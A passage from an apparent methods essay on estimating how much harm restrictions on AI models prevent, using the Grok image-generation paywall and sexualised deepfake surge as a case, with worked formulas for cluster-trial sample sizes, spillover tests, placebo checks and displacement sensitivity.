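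Some of the criticism can be tested. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports that Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom users had targeted with explicit images, said many of the accounts responsible were already paying subscribers and the paywall was "not effective at all". Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. CIR was more favourable, arguing that someone who has to supply billing information will find it harder to run several accounts or return after a ban, provided the same safeguards cover the website too.

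If the paywall still held in February and March, nearly all of the 839 users with confirmed cases were subscribers, so having to pay $8 a month and give X their details had not stopped them. Nobody knows how many others these requirements did stop. CIR's data also suggest that anonymity was not the main problem. CIR found at least a partial location for 16 of the 20 most prolific accounts, and several were old accounts rather than ones set up for the purpose. An abuser who was already posting under an established account had less to lose by giving X his card number.

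Outlook Business' *Grok Image Tool Restricted to Paying Users after Backlash over Sexualised Content* reports another objection, that a subscription reduces public scrutiny and may push abuse to places where it is harder to monitor.

### A study that could have measured the effect

Existing subscribers can serve as a comparison group because the paywall did not restrict them. Their behaviour after 9 January is a guide to how quickly the craze was fading. By 8 January X could not decently have left some countries unprotected to create a comparison group.

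X would need to sort users by whether they subscribed on 8 January, before anyone could react to the paywall, and then count the sexualised images each group made by every route, including the app and website. Someone who subscribed on 10 January to regain access would stay in the free group, because such subscriptions are one of the ways the paywall failed. The numbers here are invented.

| Status on 8 January | Images per hour before | Images per hour after |
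|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Free users | 6,000 | 1,800 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,800 |

In a simple before-and-after comparison, the paywall appears to have prevented 5,200 images an hour. But subscribers, who kept their access, also made half as many images as before. If free users would have halved their output without the paywall too, they would have made 3,000 images an hour, so the paywall prevented 1,200 of them.

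This estimate is too high if subscribers made images for people who had lost access, because those images raise the subscribers' total and make the craze seem to have faded more slowly than it did. X could check whether subscribers began to get more requests from other users after 9 January. It could also check whether the two groups' output moved in parallel between 31 December and 8 January, though such a short period would reveal only large differences.

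The next step is to count people instead of images. Many requests were replies to the victim's own post, so X could often tell whose photograph a user had asked Grok to edit. It could report how many different people were targeted each day and how many were targeted more than once. When a user uploaded a photograph in the app, X would have the picture but often not the name of the person in it, so a survey of women and teenagers would be a useful check.

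Researchers would also have to look for displacement to other sites. Displacement should have been easy to spot, because the five other leading sites for such images together produced only 79 an hour, according to TechSpot. If 2% of the 6,700 images an hour that Oh counted on X had moved to those sites, their output would have more than doubled.

The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia made a separate comparison possible. Most people who post in Indonesian or Malay live in those two countries, so the blocks should have stopped many of the users most likely to target those people. A researcher could have compared the number of new images of people who post in those languages with the number for people who post in Thai or Vietnamese. This would have measured the effect of a national block rather than the paywall, and some users would have got around the block by disguising their location.

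An outsider could have done part of this work with public posts, since subscribers normally have a visible badge. AI Forensics had collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok before the paywall, and continuing that collection in the following weeks would have allowed a rough comparison of subscribers and free users in public replies. A researcher who started collecting on 15 January would have missed most of the worst images from the surge, because by then only 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X.

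## How much data is needed, and how to test the assumptions

The Grok paywall began everywhere on the same night, so even a perfect count of images would have covered one restricted community and no unrestricted community for comparison. When researchers can restrict access in some communities and not others, the precision of their estimate depends much more on the number of communities they include than on the number of people in each.

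### Communities and people

Towns differ in how much fraud they suffer for reasons unrelated to AI, such as their residents' age and income. Following more residents of one town measures that town's fraud rate more precisely, but reveals nothing about how much other towns differ from it. In 1999 Richard Hayes and Steve Bennett published the standard formula for the number of communities a trial needs. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, write it for event rates as

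*c* = 1 + (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [(*r*₀ + *r*₁) ÷ *y* + *k*²(*r*₀² + *r*₁²)] ÷ (*r*₀ − *r*₁)².

- *c* is the number of communities in each arm (restricted and unrestricted).
- *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the yearly rates of harm per person without and with the restriction.
- *y* is the number of person-years the study observes in each community.
- *k* is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the communities' true rates divided by their average.
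- *z*₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level.
- *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

The extra 1 makes up for an approximation that is too optimistic when communities are few.

Suppose a restriction cuts harm by 20% and *k* is 0.25. If each unrestricted community has 200 events during the study, each restricted one has 160, and

*c* = 1 + 7.85 × [360 + 0.0625 × (200² + 160²)] ÷ 40² ≈ 22.9,

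so the study needs 23 communities per arm. If the harm is a hundred times rarer, with 2 events in each unrestricted community and 1.6 in each restricted one,

*c* = 1 + 7.85 × [3.6 + 0.0625 × (2² + 1.6²)] ÷ 0.4² ≈ 197.7,

so it needs 198.

The first term in the square brackets is the chance variation in individual events, and the second is the lasting difference between communities. In the 200-event case, the second term makes up 92% of the total, and observing more people doesn't reduce that term. Even with communities of unlimited size, the requirement would fall only from 23 to 22.

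A study can therefore include far fewer people if it includes more communities. At a rate of 2 events per 1,000 people a year, 23 communities with 200 events each contain 2.3 million people, while 198 communities with 2 events each contain 198,000. In practice, small communities probably vary more, and harm crosses their boundaries more easily, so the reduction in people would be smaller.

The table shows how many communities each arm needs to detect a 20% fall.

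| Events per unrestricted community | *k* = 0.125 | *k* = 0.25 | *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 23 | 84 |
| 20 | 24 | 39 | 100 |
| 2 | 183 | 198 | 259 |
| 0.1 | 3,539 | 3,554 | 3,614 |

Researchers can lower *k* by adjusting for how much harm each community suffered before the study. If earlier harm explains three-quarters of the variance between communities, *k* halves. For common harms, this cuts the number of communities needed from 23 to 8, but for rare harms it makes little difference. The formula also assumes that communities are the same size, and unequal sizes usually increase the number of communities needed.

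The last row might describe intrusions that shut down a hospital, if one community in ten has such a shutdown each year. With 50 communities in each arm, researchers would expect five shutdowns in one arm and four in the other. Even if the restriction prevented four out of five shutdowns, the study would need 149 communities per arm. Researchers can instead count a more common event, such as intrusions that reached a hospital's network without stopping its work. They then have to assume that the restriction reduces both events by the same proportion. That assumption would be wrong if the model mainly helps attackers with the final, destructive step.

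### A few very active offenders

The formula treats each event as independent of the others. When one person causes 30 events, chance has a larger effect on the total, because all 30 depend on whether that person happens to be active in the community. If the restriction changes how many offenders are active but not how much harm each does, the first term in the square brackets has to be multiplied by

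φ = Σ*m*² ÷ Σ*m*,

where *m* is the number of events each offender causes. When every offender causes one event, φ is 1.

The Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected give an idea of how large φ is. Of the 839 users with confirmed cases, 669 had one each, nine averaged 34, and the other 161 averaged 3.4, so φ was at least 8.6. If the number of events per offender varies this much, the number of communities needed per arm rises from 23 to 37 in the 200-event case and from 198 to about 1,540 in the 2-event case.

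This most affects rare harms, where researchers can least tolerate it. Reporting the result with and without the most active offenders shows how much the result depends on them. An offender who targets many communities at once is a worse problem, because harm rises and falls in all of them together, so adding communities doesn't average out the variation.

### Precise but wrong

Displacement into the unrestricted communities makes an effect easier to detect. In the 200-event example, suppose half of the prevented harm moves to unrestricted communities. Each of those communities then has 220 events, so the gap between the arms is 60 instead of 40. With 23 communities per arm, the chance of a statistically significant result rises from 80% to about 98%. Yet the net benefit has halved, to 20 events per restricted community. Detecting a true fall of that size, from 200 to 180, would take 98 communities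 per arm.

*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) reports a simulation of a network where treating some people lowers their neighbours' outcomes. The true effect was 14.5. Estimates that ignored spillovers averaged 29.4, with a standard deviation of 14.7, while those that used the correct exposure mapping averaged 15.4, with a standard deviation of 23.4. The estimates that ignored spillovers varied less, but their average was about twice the true effect. A larger sample would have reduced the variation without correcting that bias.

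When the benefit spreads to the comparison group instead, the estimate usually shrinks. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that this happens if spillovers reach only untreated people and work in the same direction as the treatment. Without those conditions, the error can go in either direction. Methods that increase precision don't correct this error. In a simulation in *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026), the true effect was 20, but strong spillovers lowered every method's estimate to about 12. The more precise methods gave narrower intervals around nearly the same wrong estimate, which makes an interval more likely to miss the true effect. Adjusting for earlier harm carries this risk too.

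### Testing for effects across boundaries

A lottery that decides who loses access can also be used to test whether harm moved between units. *Exact P-values for Network Interference* (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2015) describes a test that selects some "focal" units, holds their treatment fixed, and reshuffles everyone else's. If other units' treatment has no effect on the focal units, the focal units' outcomes would have been the same under every shuffle.

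Suppose twelve towns form six neighbouring pairs, and the researcher names one town in each pair as focal. A lottery then restricts access in three of the twelve towns, all of them non-focal. Fraud is 11, 12 and 13 cases per 1,000 in the focal towns next to a restricted town, and 9, 10 and 10 in the other three focal towns, a difference in means of 2.3. The lottery could have picked any of 20 combinations of three non-focal towns. Only the actual combination gives a difference that large, so the p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05.

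To test whether displacement exceeded a tolerable amount, Liu and colleagues change the hypothesis to say that no unit's spillover is larger than a chosen limit. With a limit of one case per 1,000, each shuffle adds one case to any focal town that gains a restricted neighbour and subtracts one from any that loses it. Three of the 20 combinations now give a difference of at least 2.3, so the p-value is 0.15. The data are evidence of some displacement, but not of displacement above one case per 1,000 in any town.

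Athey and colleagues' method can also test whether effects stop at a given distance, or whether a map of strong links is enough. The choice of focal units affects the test's power but not its validity, if the researcher chooses them without looking at the lottery's result or the outcomes. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) lets the choice depend on the lottery's result if the shuffles account for this.

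A high p-value is weak evidence that harm was not displaced, especially with only six focal towns. The test compares focal towns with one another, so it also can't detect displacement that reaches all of them equally, as online fraud might. A low p-value can mislead too. Liu and colleagues warn that their tests may reject a hypothesis about spillovers because the assumed exposure mapping is wrong.

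### Widening the map

Karwa and colleagues note that the assumption about who can affect whom still holds when the researcher's list includes irrelevant people, as long as it includes all the relevant ones. This suggests widening the list to see whether the estimate changes. Suppose the estimate is three fake images prevented when the list covers each woman's contacts, six when it adds her schoolmates, and 6.2 when it adds everyone in her town. The contacts-only list was too narrow, and the schoolmates seem to account for most of what it missed. If the estimate keeps growing each time the list widens, even the widest list may be too narrow.

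A narrower or cruder map can make the estimate too small or even give it the wrong sign. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects Using Exposure Contrasts* (2024) proves that, even in a randomised trial, an estimate can have the opposite sign to the effect on every individual if the map is wrong and the lottery assigns some units to treatment together.

Counting only the number of restricted users can mislead when the lottery doesn't restrict them independently. Fiona's three users have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the second and third share a household, so the lottery always restricts both or neither. When exactly one user is restricted, it is always the first, and Fiona gets three images a month. When exactly two are restricted, they are always the second and third, and she gets seven. An analyst who only counts restricted users would conclude that restricting a second user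 more than doubles the harm, although every restriction reduces it.

### False outcomes and false dates

Without a lottery, researchers can test their assumptions with a negative control, which *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes as a check for an association that should be absent if the assumptions hold. For a restriction meant to reduce AI-written scam messages, the control might be fraud using physically stolen bank cards. Victims report both crimes to the same police service, so a change in reporting would affect both. If scam messages fall by 15% and stolen-card fraud by 10%, most of the apparent effect probably has another cause. A control works only if offenders don't switch to it when they lose the model, since that displacement would make it rise.

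In a similar check, the researcher pretends that the restriction began earlier and repeats the whole analysis. The estimated effect should be close to zero. A clear effect means that the method is picking up an existing trend or that people reacted early. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) uses a randomly chosen earlier date and finds an effect close to zero. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), which estimates how much traffic publishers lost after blocking AI crawlers, also assigns false blocking dates to publishers that never blocked. None of the resulting estimates was statistically significant, but they were noisy, so the check could have missed a moderate bias.

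Account bans need a stricter test, because developers tend to ban users when their misuse is at its height and might soon have fallen anyway. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, measured this kind of error in the Google searches people make after a chatbot answers them. They inserted false timestamps at moments when people were browsing just as busily but had received no answer. The false timestamps reproduced 76% of the apparent increase in searches (95% interval 64% to 88%). A developer could do the same for bans by picking moments when unbanned accounts were as active as banned accounts were at the time of their bans, then measuring how far the unbanned accounts' misuse fell afterwards.

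Iannelli and Ai also found that passing a placebo check proves little. They simulated data with no true effect, in which the timing of events depended on details of recent activity that their matching ignored. The matched comparison still showed an effect, and a single placebo check of realistic size could not detect the error. Their company, Scrunch AI, withholds its panel size and raw data, so outsiders can't repeat the main analysis. However, public records of Wikipedia editing show a similar pattern.

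### The floor on placebo p-values

When only one place has a restriction, researchers often rank its estimate among placebo estimates for unrestricted places, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did for deepfake forums. Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, write the resulting p-value as

*p* = (number of places whose estimate is at least as extreme as the restricted place's) ÷ *N*,

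where *N* counts all the places, including the restricted one. The restricted place always counts itself, so *p* can't be lower than 1/*N*. In a well-known study of California's 1988 tobacco tax, California ranked first of 39 states and *p* was 1/39, or 0.026. With fewer than 20 places, no effect, however large, can be significant at the 5% level.

Spillovers make this worse by reducing the number of usable places. If a researcher with 24 places drops five because displaced harm may have reached them, the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.042 to 0.053, so the cleaner comparison can no longer reach significance at the 5% level.

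False dates can add comparisons. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) had only six comparison places, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/7. Adding seven false dates lowered that to 1/14. But the dates were only three months apart, so the seven analyses used much of the same data and are weaker evidence than seven more places would be.

Lei and Sudijono instead leave out two places at a time, which gives far more comparisons. For California this lowers *p* only slightly, to 0.024. Their method, like the usual one, starts by assuming that every place was equally likely to get the policy. The California result could lose significance if states' chances differed from equal by a factor of about 1.4. That is a narrow margin, because governments often act where harm is worst.

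### How much unseen displacement would change the answer

Researchers who can't measure displacement can still calculate how much of it would overturn their result. Suppose a comparison of two equally large cities suggests that a restriction prevented *E* cases, and a share *d* of the harm it prevented in the restricted city moved elsewhere. If all of it moved to the comparison city,

net benefit = *E* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 + *d*).

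If it moved outside both cities, the net benefit is *E* × (1 − *d*). For an estimate of 450 cases:

| Share displaced | Net benefit if harm moved to the comparison city | Net benefit if it moved outside both cities |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 450 | 450 |
| 18%, as with car theft in Mexico | 313 | 369 |
| 50% | 150 | 225 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. If the interval around the estimate of 450 runs from 250 to 650 and any share up to 50% is plausible, the net benefit could be anywhere from 83 to 650.

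Researchers should make this calculation separately for each kind of harm. In the Bogotá policing experiment, Blattman and colleagues found no clear fall in total crime, but suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5% across the city. A policy that leaves the number of crimes unchanged can still do good if the crimes that remain are less serious.

### How long an estimate lasts

The benefit of a restriction depends on what offenders would use instead. In the fraud example, restricting 50 fraudsters spared 300 people a month, because each cheated four people instead of ten. If a new open-weight model lets them cheat eight people each, the same restriction spares 100 a month, and the original estimate, though correct when it was made, is out of date.

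A fading effect limits how long researchers should collect data. Suppose each unrestricted community has 2 events a month, and the restriction cuts harm by 20% until an equivalent open-weight model appears after five months, then by 3.3%. A five-month study needs 57 communities per arm. A year-long study needs 144 because the later months dilute the effect. It would need only 36 if the 20% reduction lasted all year.

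Withdrawing a model from fraudsters who have already learned from it may prevent less harm than never releasing it to them. Felton makes a similar point about social media, where joining for the first time and quitting after two years are different treatments because habits formed during use may persist. An estimate from a withdrawal is therefore an unreliable guide to the effect of restricting the next model before release.

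There seems to be no standard rule for retiring an estimate. Researchers could publish the conditions under which theirs expires, along with the result.

| What to monitor | When to retire the estimate |
|---|---|
| The best unrestricted model's score on the task offenders need | It matches the restricted model's score at the time of the study |
| The share of restricted users who have switched or regained access | It rises well above its level during the study |
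| The access rule and the model's filters | The developer changes either one substantially |
| How offenders commit the harm | Methods that were rare during the study become common |

The first of these is the easiest to track because evaluators already test new models on tasks such as hacking. A matching score doesn't prove that offenders have switched, but it is a good reason to measure the effect again.

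### Judging a published estimate

A reader can check most of the following from a study's methods section.

1. The study states which two patterns of restriction it compares, and for which bystanders.
2. It counts harm from every tool, not only from the restricted model.
3. It reports how many separate communities had different access. Millions of posts from two platforms are still only two communities.
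4. It looks for displaced harm in the comparison group and beyond, or calculates how much would overturn the result.
5. It reports every placebo check, including those that failed, and the lowest p-value each could have produced.
6. If it found no effect, its interval is narrow enough to exclude an effect worth having.
7. It says which substitutes offenders had at the time, and those are still the best ones available.
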